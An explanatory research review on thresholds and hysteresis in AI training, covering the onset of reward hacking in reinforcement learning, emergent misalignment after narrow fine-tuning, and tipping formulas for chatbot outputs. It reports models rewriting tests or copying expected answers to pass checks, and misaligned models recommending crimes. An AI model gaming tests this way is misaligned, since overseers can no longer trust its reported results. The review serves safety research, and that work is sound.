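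The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data is a proper control parameter for the whole pipeline. In the reinforcement learning stage, however, it changes the starting point of training but not the reward. A critical level of contamination, if one exists, could therefore be a boundary between two basins of attraction that both exist at every level of contamination, with no state gaining or losing stability.

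### Predicting the onset from smaller runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict before training starts when hacking will take over. They collected 325 runs of models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. The runs covered 33 recipes, which differed in settings such as the model, learning rate, problem order and number of attempts per problem. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

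The hacking rate before training did not determine when the onset came. One model that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach hacking in half its attempts than one that hacked less. Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed. Chance plausibly plays a large part early on. If 0.1% of attempts are hacks and each step draws 256 attempts, 77% of steps contain no hack to reinforce. With 1,024 attempts per step, that share falls to 36%. This fits the finding that more attempts per problem can make the onset earlier.

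SimHack simulates training without modeling the network's weights. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At every simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, compares their rewards as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for all the problems, so a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. With 992 problems and two behaviors that can spread, the simulator would have to track about 3.9 million possible influences. SimHack compresses them by giving each behavior on each problem two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences others and one for how others influence it, which makes the dynamics low-rank.

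The simulator assumes low-rank dynamics, which resemble dominant modes. Its success shows that a few directions are enough to predict the onset of reward hacking, but not that a few directions in weight space govern the change or that any of them is close to losing stability.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight recipes.

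| Method | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

SimHack, a simulator trained on a small model, predicted the onset of reward hacking better than five runs of the actual recipe did. This is impressive, but it is partly because the real runs varied so much. One of the eight recipes shows zero error for both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five runs. SimHack was hardly better than the five runs at predicting early onsets, those in the fastest fifth of runs, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop training in time.

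They also used SimHack to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. In the growth model, the new orders probably lowered s without making it negative, which delayed hacking but left the hack-free state unstable. A run that ends before onset is therefore no evidence that its recipe is below a threshold, just as a short grokking run with weak weight decay is no evidence that the network will never generalize.

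### Failed hacking, retreat and rebound

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a pattern that the one-variable model cannot produce. They trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the test function, but didn't suggest it. For about the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts but still failed, because the new tests contained checks that their own code couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Hacking then returned and came to dominate, with harmless print statements in place of the checks. The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds.

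If s is constant, p can only rise or only fall. A decline followed by a rise requires either that s changes sign during training or that p combines behaviors with different rewards. Two kinds of hack are enough for the second case. Suppose that half of all attempts use a failing hack, which declines relative to honest attempts at a rate of 0.2 per step, and that 0.1% use a working hack, which grows relative to them at a rate of 0.25. The total hacking rate falls from 50% to 11% by step 13, returns to 51% at step 25 and reaches 98% at step 40. The working hack grows the whole time and no parameter changes, but someone watching only the total would conclude at step 13 that training was eliminating hacking.

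Wu and Tang suggest instead that the models learned during the retreat what kind of output passes, and that this led them to a better hack. Counting the print-statement hacks in the first 10 steps would help distinguish the two explanations. If these hacks were already present and increasing, selection alone could explain the rebound.

Their other experiments show that reward for honest solutions acts as damping. When they limited how many correct solutions per step could contribute to the update, lower limits made the retreat shorter and the rebound earlier. With easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly and never rebounded, while the other solved fewer and still rebounded. Problem difficulty could therefore be a control parameter with a threshold, but two difficulty levels and runs of limited length aren't enough to establish that.

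### When nobody knows the loophole

These predictions depend heavily on someone already knowing the loophole. SimHack needs a detector that labels each attempt as a hack or not, reference runs in which the hack spreads, and an estimate of how often the untrained model uses the hack. Its list of influences also applies only to the problems it was fitted on. Deng and colleagues studied two loopholes, one that lets the model write its own tests and one that rewards code that only reproduces the visible examples. They refitted the simulator on runs with the second loophole and did not report whether a simulator fitted to one loophole could predict the other.

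In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scores from another language model and deliberately added a flaw, a bonus for a chosen feature such as self-praise or particular words. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and did not appear in the other two. It tended to start earlier if the feature had been correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps, so early data could help predict onset, but only if one knew which feature to count. Even then, the onset step depends partly on the cutoff used to define it. In one setting, reasonable cutoffs placed it anywhere between steps 301 and 443.

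Hacks can also change form. Khalifa and colleagues had trained a 7-billion-parameter model to override tests. When it was later evaluated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 38% of its solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, up from 3% before any training, mostly because it now copied the expected answers into its code. A detector for edited test files would have missed this. Models also differ in how readily they carry hacks over to new problems. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports that hacking was harder to elicit than expected with 26 types of exploit. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models rarely generalize hacking from one problem to another. SimHack's runs used Qwen 3 models too, but with a single loophole that worked on every problem.

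Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify a hack however rare it is, and that rarity only slows the process. Its evidence covers starting shares only down to 0.16%. For a hack that occurs once in 10 million attempts, the simple model with s = 0.1 predicts an onset after about 160 steps. But a run that draws 256 attempts per step would need about 39,000 steps on average to produce the hack for the first time. The onset then depends mainly on when the hack first occurs, and nobody can calculate that waiting time without knowing how likely the hack is.

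The sign of s is easier to predict than the date of onset. Any exploit that reliably earns full reward has an advantage over honest attempts on a problem the model usually fails. Developers can therefore measure honest success on each problem before training to identify where an unknown hack would grow fastest, even though they cannot say whether such a hack exists.

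## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples from one narrow area can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterward, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the requests explained that the flawed code was for a security course, so the code alone can't be the cause.

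Reward hacking can also lead to broader misalignment, but in narrow fine-tuning the bad behavior is in the training data from the start, so researchers can easily vary how much of it there is.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model fine-tuned on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also produced the effect by using reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers.

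The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of responses to eight selected questions, but in 6% of responses to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### How much bad data it takes

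The natural control parameter is the share of bad examples in the training data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. Mild misalignment had appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, or 25% of the health advice was wrong.

The model had begun to change before the apparent threshold. A feature of its internal activity linked to misalignment rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score counts only answers beyond a cutoff, so it could easily miss this early change.

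The apparent threshold also depends on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then tested them on the eight standard questions, both alone and with an added instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the prompts resemble the coding data.

| Model | Prompt | Misaligned at 20% insecure code | Misaligned at 90% insecure code |
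|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | standard | below 0.4% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | Python string | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | below 2.1% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Python string | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Betley and colleagues had found a rate of about 20% for GPT-4o on these questions after training it only on insecure code. If the two studies are comparable, nearly the whole rise on standard prompts happens in the last tenth of the range. With the Python instruction, most of GPT-4o's change had already happened by the 20% mark. The chat examples probably teach the model to behave well on prompts that look like chat, and this protection fails only when almost no chat examples are left. If so, the steep rise reflects which prompts the good data covers, and it doesn't require any state to lose stability.

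Misalignment varied less regularly on individual questions than on average. On some questions it appeared abruptly above a certain share of insecure code, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. A single critical share for the whole model would not produce this pattern.

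### Why the share alone is not enough

Two datasets with the same share of bad examples can lead to very different rates of misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each bad example contributes to misalignment, then trained new models on selected examples. One selection of 5% of the bad data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another of the same size led to only 20%. Both selections consisted entirely of bad advice.

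Training on a random 5% of the 5,900 bad examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. Training on 1% produced little, but at 16 examples per step, that is only about four steps of training. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% still had almost no effect. The minimum amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment therefore depends partly on how long training lasts, as does the apparent lower limit on weight decay in grokking.

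Format also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. On average, the code version produced about half as much misalignment as the advice version.

The training method can change the result even when the data are identical. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. The adapters' rank limits how many independent directions they can use. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The misalignment rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 1.3% at rank 64, and near zero when they updated all the weights. But when they updated all the weights using bad medical advice, the rate was about 22%.

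To find a critical share, an experimenter would therefore have to fix the selection of examples, their format, the training method and the length of training. The threshold might easily change if any of these did.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) related misalignment to the training loss instead. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations, so a fall in the loss from 1.0 to 0.5 adds about as much misalignment as a fall from 0.5 to 0.25. This relationship has no critical loss at which behavior switches. But the loss is a result of training, not a setting, so it can't serve as the control parameter.

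Zhang and colleagues also varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping to find a solution that fit the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found none that was meaningfully better, and the differences between runs shrank as they evaluated more answers. Hysteresis requires two stable states at the same setting, so this result counts against it, but only weakly, because all the runs they compared started from the same aligned model and a second state might be reachable only from a different starting point.

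### A steady push without a waiting period

The gradient of the loss on a fixed set of bad examples is a steady drive that acts from the first step. Nadaf calculated how the first update would change the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code would raise that probability more than the same code with an educational explanation. The difference was consistent but small, about 7% of the effect the two shared. The calculation also predicted how much the answers to each question would shift over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but most of that correlation reflects how easily answers to a given question move under any fine-tuning.

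If the aligned state were stable at first and became unstable partway through training, the first step should not predict the later changes this well. The measurements fit better with the data pushing the model away from its starting point immediately.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive an equation for such changes. One term, the driving force, depends on the training data. Another, the rebound force, depends on the model's current answers and resists further change. The equation becomes very simple if each answer is a single token, good and bad answers share no tokens, the training answers of each kind resemble the model's own, and learning one token has no effect on others:

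dq/dt = c q(1 − q)(m − q)

Here q is the probability of a bad answer, m is the share of bad answers in the data, and c is a positive constant that is larger when the answers are less varied.

For any m between 0 and 1, q = 0 is unstable and q = m is stable. A model trained on 30% bad answers would end up giving bad answers 30% of the time, whatever mixture of the two it started from. If m rose to 40% and then returned to 30%, the model's share of bad answers would do the same. This version has no threshold at an intermediate share and no hysteresis.

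In emergent misalignment, training on one topic changes the answers on another. The simple version of the equation leaves out these influences between topics. The full equation includes them, but Huang and colleagues assume that their relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. A threshold could still arise if the influences grew stronger as the model became more misaligned, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

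### The toxic persona and other directions

A few directions in a model's internal activity strongly affect emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after bad fine-tuning, then tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes.

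Wang and colleagues named the most effective feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Its activity also perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models they examined. They suggest that a model learns many such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them and who also behaves badly on other topics.

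Nadaf found a related structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf ran identical answers through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. For each of four topics, the differences in the model's activity defined a subspace with four dimensions out of 5,120. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the four topics' subspaces overlapped at 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

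When Nadaf removed this structure from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding increasing amounts of the structure to the original model raised misalignment from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%. However, removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that one can block the broad effect while keeping the narrow one.

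Models fine-tuned on different data also appear to use some of the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction, and three heads appeared in the top five for every copy. Restoring the top five to their original behavior lowered misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, while restoring random heads from the same layers gave an average of 55.3%. The medical model improved much less, from 38.9% to 22.9%, so other components must matter in that model.

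Those three datasets all consist of advice, and the agreement does not extend to code. Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

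They then removed misalignment directions from the model they had trained on bad medical advice, which had a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A developer who assumed that only one misalignment direction exists could therefore more than triple a model's misalignment rate while trying to reduce it.

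A similar reversal can happen during training. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions had no such effect. This does not directly contradict Nadaf's result, because steering adds a fixed push in the opposite direction, which training can compensate for, while Nadaf's method sets the activity along the chosen directions to zero.

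The results fit a small set of related directions better than a single universal one. Two fine-tunes can use perpendicular directions within the same four-dimensional subspace, so the low similarity that Li and colleagues found doesn't rule out a shared subspace. Drake and Eberstadt also conclude that the sharing is only partial.

A few influential directions are still not evidence of a bifurcation, as Hazelden and Shea-Brown warned for recurrent networks. Near a threshold, the curvature of the loss along the dominant direction should approach zero. Nadaf measured curvature along a related set of directions in weight space before fine-tuning. The loss was about seven times as strongly curved along these directions together as along a random set of the same size, and it was not flat along any of them. The original model therefore shows no sign of being close to a threshold along these directions,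 although new data change the loss, so stability could still be lost during fine-tuning.

### Quick recovery with lasting traces

Emergent misalignment is easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues report that about 200 benign examples fully suppressed it in a GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. With secure code, 35 steps of four examples each were enough. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the misalignment score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

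Huang and colleagues saw equally quick recovery in several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the length of the bad training did not affect recovery. They then tested whether recovered models had fully returned to their original state. For each length of bad training, they chose a recovered version whose misalignment score matched the original model's and trained it on the bad data again. The longer the first exposure had lasted, the faster the model relapsed.

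The misalignment score therefore captures only part of a model's state, since two models with the same score can respond differently to the same further training. This is a form of memory but not hysteresis, because the models differ in how fast they change, not in where they settle.

Dubiński and colleagues found another trace after training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign chat examples. Misalignment on standard questions fell to nearly zero, but with the Python instruction it was still 0.41%, about ten times as high. That rate is low, but the original model never gave such answers in this test. At four examples per step, the trace had by then lasted 2,500 steps, whereas most of the misalignment disappears within 35. Recovery seems to have a fast part and a slow part, and an experiment that stops after the fast part will miss the slow one.

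### Cycles of good and bad advice

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 finance questions. Some runs trained on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and others on safe, then risky, then safe. They repeated the experiment with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Every 25 training steps, they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and another language model judged the answers.

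Misalignment rose sharply soon after the bad training began, then dropped within about 40 examples once training switched to good advice. In the bad–good–bad runs, it stayed low during the second round of bad training, although the same data had misaligned the model the first time.

This result came from a flaw in the data, so it isn't good evidence that history matters. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so each switch changed both the quality and the length of the answers. Rao and colleagues made new safe answers of similar length to the risky ones and ran the cycle again. This time, the second round of bad training misaligned the model again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. They also report that the apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length.

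That last point casts some doubt on other reports of quick recovery, which may not have matched the length of good and bad answers. It doesn't refute them, since the models and data differ. Researchers could easily check by repeating the recovery experiments with answers of equal length.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the transition. Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter changes direction sharply when misalignment emerges. Comparing the adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five can reveal such a change. Rao and colleagues found one spike in this measure, around step 200 of the first bad phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. The spike did not recur in the later phases, when the measure fluctuated whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradient showed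 no clear spike at the transition either, though it was generally lower during good training.

If misalignment began at a bifurcation that this measure could detect, the adapter's path should have turned each time the model became misaligned. The absence of a turn weakens the case for an abrupt internal change but doesn't rule one out, because a turn doesn't measure an eigenvalue, and a loss of stability need not produce a turn.

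### How to test for hysteresis

The cycles don't test for hysteresis, because they use only two settings, 0% and 100% bad data. A system can have strong hysteresis at intermediate settings and none at the two extremes. The earlier equation dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵, for example, has hysteresis only for μ between −1/4 and 0, so someone who switched between μ = −0.3 and μ = 0.1 would see full recovery every time and miss the hysteresis in between.

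The phases also had a fixed length, so it is unknown whether the model's behavior had settled before the next phase began. Because the share of bad data jumped from one extreme to the other, the experiment could not show the share at which behavior changes in either direction.

A proper test would raise the share of bad data in small steps, say from 0% to 100% by 10 points at a time, and then lower it the same way. Training at each share would start from the weights produced at the previous share and continue until the model stopped changing. If there were hysteresis, the misalignment rate at the same share would settle at one value on the way up and another on the way down. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports this kind of path dependence in a different training setting, so such experiments are feasible in models with 7 billion parameters.

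Rao and colleagues' paired answers suit this well. The questions could stay the same while only the proportion of good to bad answers changes. The paired answers should have the same length and format. Some bad examples have far more influence than others, so each proportion should use the same bad examples whether the share of bad answers is rising or falling. The learning rate should stay constant, because a rate that falls toward zero would stop the model from changing before it settled.

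The main danger is changing the share of bad data before the model has settled, because the lag creates a loop that looks like hysteresis. Suppose the settled misalignment rate rises by 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of bad data, and the model closes 63% of the remaining gap in every 100 steps. If each share is held for 100 steps, the measured rate is about 2.3 points too low on the way up and 2.3 points too high on the way down, which produces a false loop 4.7 points wide. With 300 steps per share, the loop shrinks to 0.4 points. Experimenters should therefore run the whole sweep at two speeds. A loop that shrinks toward zero at the slower speed is only delay, while one that keeps its width is good evidence of hysteresis.

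The slow traces that Dubiński and colleagues found suggest that the model could take thousands of steps to settle at each share. It would then see a dataset of 6,000 examples many times and might memorize it, so the test needs more examples. The test should also include prompts that resemble the training data and use a continuous score instead of a cutoff.

To help distinguish a bifurcation from a steep but smooth response, researchers could push the settled weights slightly toward misalignment at each share and measure how quickly training brings them back. If recovery slows as the share approaches a critical value, that would point to a bifurcation. In the simple equation for q, by contrast, the recovery rate is c m(1 − m), which stays above zero at every intermediate share.

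A smaller first test needs only two runs, one starting from the original model and the other from a fully misaligned copy. Both would train on the same half-good, half-bad mixture until their misalignment rates stopped changing. A full sweep would be worth running if the final rates differed. Matching rates would be no sign of hysteresis at that share of bad data, although it could still exist at other shares.

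## Whether thresholds can be computed in advance and crossings undone

A sweep for hysteresis finds a threshold by crossing it. Developers would rather calculate the threshold beforehand, and optimists argue that they can once they know the mechanism. In a Hopf bifurcation, for example, one process adds energy and another removes it, so measuring both at safe settings lets developers calculate where they will cancel. A few thresholds in AI can already be calculated in advance. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness reaches 2/η, and the Dirac-GAN becomes unstable when the step size reaches γ/c².

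### Two bridges that misbehaved first

The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London, swayed sideways on its opening day in June 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at once. The swaying died down when people left or stopped walking. The bridge closed two days later, and engineers from Arup, which designed its structure, sent test crowds across it. They reported in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the deck's sideways velocity and added to its motion, so each walker acted as a small negative damper.

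The critical number of walkers follows directly. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, write it as

N = −c₀/σ

where c₀ is the damping of the empty bridge and σ is the average damping that one walker adds, which is usually negative. Their simulations use c₀ = 29,251 newton-seconds per meter. If each walker contributed −180, for example, the 163rd would make the total damping negative. Doubling the bridge's own damping would double the critical number, and Arup chose to add dampers rather than stiffen the structure.

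The Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved in the wind from its opening in July 1940 and collapsed that November, after the deck began to twist. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of the wind but not for the forces that a moving deck creates. Aircraft engineers already had a theory of flutter for wings, but there was no standard way to measure the corresponding forces on bridge decks until 1971, when Robert Scanlan and John Tomko published a wind-tunnel method. Engineers can now compute the wind speed at which a deck will flutter before they build it, but they worked out the mechanism only after the Tacoma Narrows collapse.

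The Millennium Bridge followed the same order, although there had been earlier signs. Belykh and colleagues list a German footbridge that swayed under a crowd in 1972, and someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge doing the same in 1975. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues concluded in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001) that any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 Hz could behave this way under enough people. But nobody had measured the sideways force of the pedestrians before the bridge closed, so nobody could have calculated how many people it would take.

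Researchers later revised the explanation too. Arup's engineers thought walkers fell into step with the deck and pushed it in time with its motion. A model built on this idea, in *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* (2005), closely matched the full-scale tests. Belykh and colleagues argue instead that the swaying causes the synchronized steps. They simulated three kinds of walker and added them to the bridge one at a time. The swaying began when the total damping turned negative, and any synchronization came afterward, even with walkers who synchronize easily.

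The rule for the critical number still holds after this revision because it depends only on how much damping a walker adds. Applying it to other bridges is riskier. Negative damping can occur in a bridge that swings at 0.4 Hz, which would seem safe if synchronization were the cause, since people can hardly walk slowly enough to match it. The predicted critical numbers also vary widely with how people place their feet, and at some frequencies walkers steady the bridge. ENR's *New explanation given for London's wobbling Millennium Bridge after two decades* describes the result as a way to estimate the damping a bridge needs, not a "magic formula".

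### A formula for when a chatbot tips

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to derive a similar formula for chatbots that predicts how far into a response the output will tip from desirable to undesirable content. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) derives the first version, for a single attention head.

The head represents each word as a vector and forms a weighted average of the vectors in the text so far. The next output is the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with that average. (A dot product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions.) Let A stand for the prompt, B for desirable content and D for undesirable content. After n desirable outputs, the average contains one A with a weight proportional to e^(A·B) and n copies of B, each with a weight proportional to e^(B·B).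 D catches up with B when n reaches

n* = [A·(B − D) / B·(D − B)] × e^(B·(A − B))

The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favors desirable content. The denominator measures how much each desirable output favors undesirable content as the next output. The denominator can be positive because a long vector D can have a larger dot product with B than B has with itself. As desirable outputs accumulate, they dilute the prompt's influence, and eventually their pull toward D outweighs it.

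If A = (2, 1), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.2, −1.4), then A·B = 2, A·D = 1, B·B = 1 and B·D = 1.2. This gives n* ≈ 13.6, so the head produces 14 desirable outputs and then switches. If the other products in the formula stayed the same, it would produce 28 with B·D at 1.1 and 272 with B·D at 1.01. If B·D were 1 or less, it would never switch.

n* is a waiting time, not a critical value of a control parameter, since nobody can hold the number of outputs fixed while the system settles. The formula does contain a threshold, at B·D = B·B. A run of desirable outputs can sustain itself indefinitely when B·D is below B·B, but must end when B·D is above it. Training determines these dot products, so in principle they could vary smoothly. But the output is a choice between discrete candidates, so the usual eigenvalue test doesn't apply.

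Johnson and Huo expect the vectors of polite words such as "please" to be nearly perpendicular to both B and D. If so, adding these words to a prompt would hardly change n*.

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the derivation to many layers. In each layer, every position keeps its vector and adds a weighted average of its own vector and those before it. The result is a mixture of prompt and desirable content, and the output tips when the prompt's share of the mixture falls to

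f* = B·(D − B) / ((A − B)·(B − D))

In the example above, this share is one-sixth. Each extra layer puts some prompt content back into every position, so deeper models tip later.

To get a closed formula, they drop the normalization of activity and the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a typical transformer's weights. They also replace the learned attention matrices with the identity, use one head per layer, ignore word order and allow only three kinds of content. To support these simplifications, they show that GPT-2 stripped down to attention alone still tips into repeating itself, though it repeats different words.

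### What the tests of the formula covered

For real models, Huo and Johnson measure the vectors instead of assuming them. They average a model's internal activity over six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", to get B, and over six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat", to get D. Then they ask the model a question, let it generate one token and compute x = C·(D − B), where C represents the text so far. A positive x predicts that undesirable content will appear immediately, and a negative x predicts that it will appear later or never.

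Huo and Johnson tested the method on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, using three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The method correctly distinguished immediate from delayed tipping in 19 of 21 cases. This tests the sign of x but not the value of n*. The cases aren't independent, since they share three questions and the models come from three developers. Huo and Johnson list this dependence as a limitation, along with an uneven split between the two outcomes. If most cases had the same outcome, always guessing that outcome would also score well.

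An earlier paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), reports that tests on six transformer models confirmed the quantitative predictions. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) comes closer to testing the waiting time in a controlled setting. Johnson and Huo ran one complete transformer block with 50 different sets of random weights. The simple formula predicted tipping at step 4, and the block tipped at step 5.1 on average. However, they built the block's attention matrices from the formula's simple matrices plus a little noise, so the close agreement is weak evidence about trained models. Their protocol for the seven real models already records both the predicted and the observed n*. Comparing the two would be a much harder test than the two-way classification.

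The evidence from commercial chatbots is weaker. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts. A second study tested ten chatbots in conversations that escalated toward violence, and rates of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo match features of these results to terms in their formula, but nobody measured x inside those chatbots. The threefold difference between products in the same test also suggests that developers' choices strongly affect whether a model tips.

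They also used Stanford chat logs, containing 207,443 chatbot turns, from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A higher share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation strongly predicted more of it later, with an odds ratio of 4.7, while the length of the conversation made no measurable difference. This fits the formula and counts against the idea that models simply degrade in long conversations. But the same correlation would appear if some conversations had a riskier topic from the start, which they may have. The analysis used labels on the messages, not the models' internal activity.

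Huo and Johnson conclude that a broad class of AI failures is a "foreseeable engineering risk". The abstract of a lecture by Johnson, in PSW Science's *The 2,523rd Meeting of the Society*, says that such failures are therefore product defects for which developers could be liable. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that a developer with access to a model's activity can often tell whether the model leans toward the bad answers on a topic someone has already identified. That is useful, but like SimHack's predictions of reward hacking, it requires knowing the bad behavior beforehand. It also requires a trained model, so it can't identify a dangerous training setting before anyone has trained a model with that setting.

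### Why onset could be hard and irreversible

Pessimists doubt that anyone would detect a threshold before it is crossed. At the Millennium Bridge, Arup's engineers found no sign of the swaying effect below the critical number of pedestrians, and they warned that a bridge's stability under lighter loads does not predict how it will behave above that number. The bridge recovered when people left, but an AI system with a hard onset might stay in its new state after the cause is removed.

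The clearest theoretical example is in *Phase transitions of neural networks* (Kinzel, 1997), which describes a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights that gives yes-or-no answers. In this case, every weight must be +1 or −1. The perceptron learns through a noisy training process from examples labeled by a second perceptron, the teacher. Its behavior depends on one number, the examples per weight divided by the noise level.

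As this number rises, the error on new examples at first falls gradually. By Kinzel's equations, it is still about 30% at 1.69. Above 1.69, a perfect copy of the teacher is the more favorable state, but the imperfect state remains stable until 2.08, where it disappears and the error drops from about 19% to zero. The perfect state is stable at any positive amount of data, so if the network is large enough, removing examples afterward leaves the perfect solution in place. This is an extreme form of hysteresis.

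Kinzel's result assumes infinitely many weights, strong noise and training that lasts long enough to reach thermal equilibrium, the long-run balance between fitting the data and random change. It also depends on restricting each weight to two values. In the 1992 analysis by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby that Kinzel draws on, perceptrons with continuous weights improve gradually. Modern networks have continuous weights, so the example shows that a hard onset is possible in learning but not that it is likely.

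Kinzel also reports that Hopfield networks abruptly lose their stored patterns above about 0.14 patterns per neuron. The network that Essex and colleagues trained stored only about 0.07 patterns per neuron and still blended two of its six patterns. Its neurons and learning rule were different, but the comparison shows why a threshold calculated for a typical, infinitely large network may not hold for a particular small one.

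*Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of hysteresis in trained networks as well, in this case restricted Boltzmann machines. These networks assign an energy to every possible input and generate samples that mostly have low energy. Early in training, the samples form a single cloud. When w, the strength of the strongest pattern in the weights, passes a critical value, the cloud splits in two. The onset is soft, meaning that the two halves move apart gradually rather than jumping. Later splits follow as the network learns further patterns.

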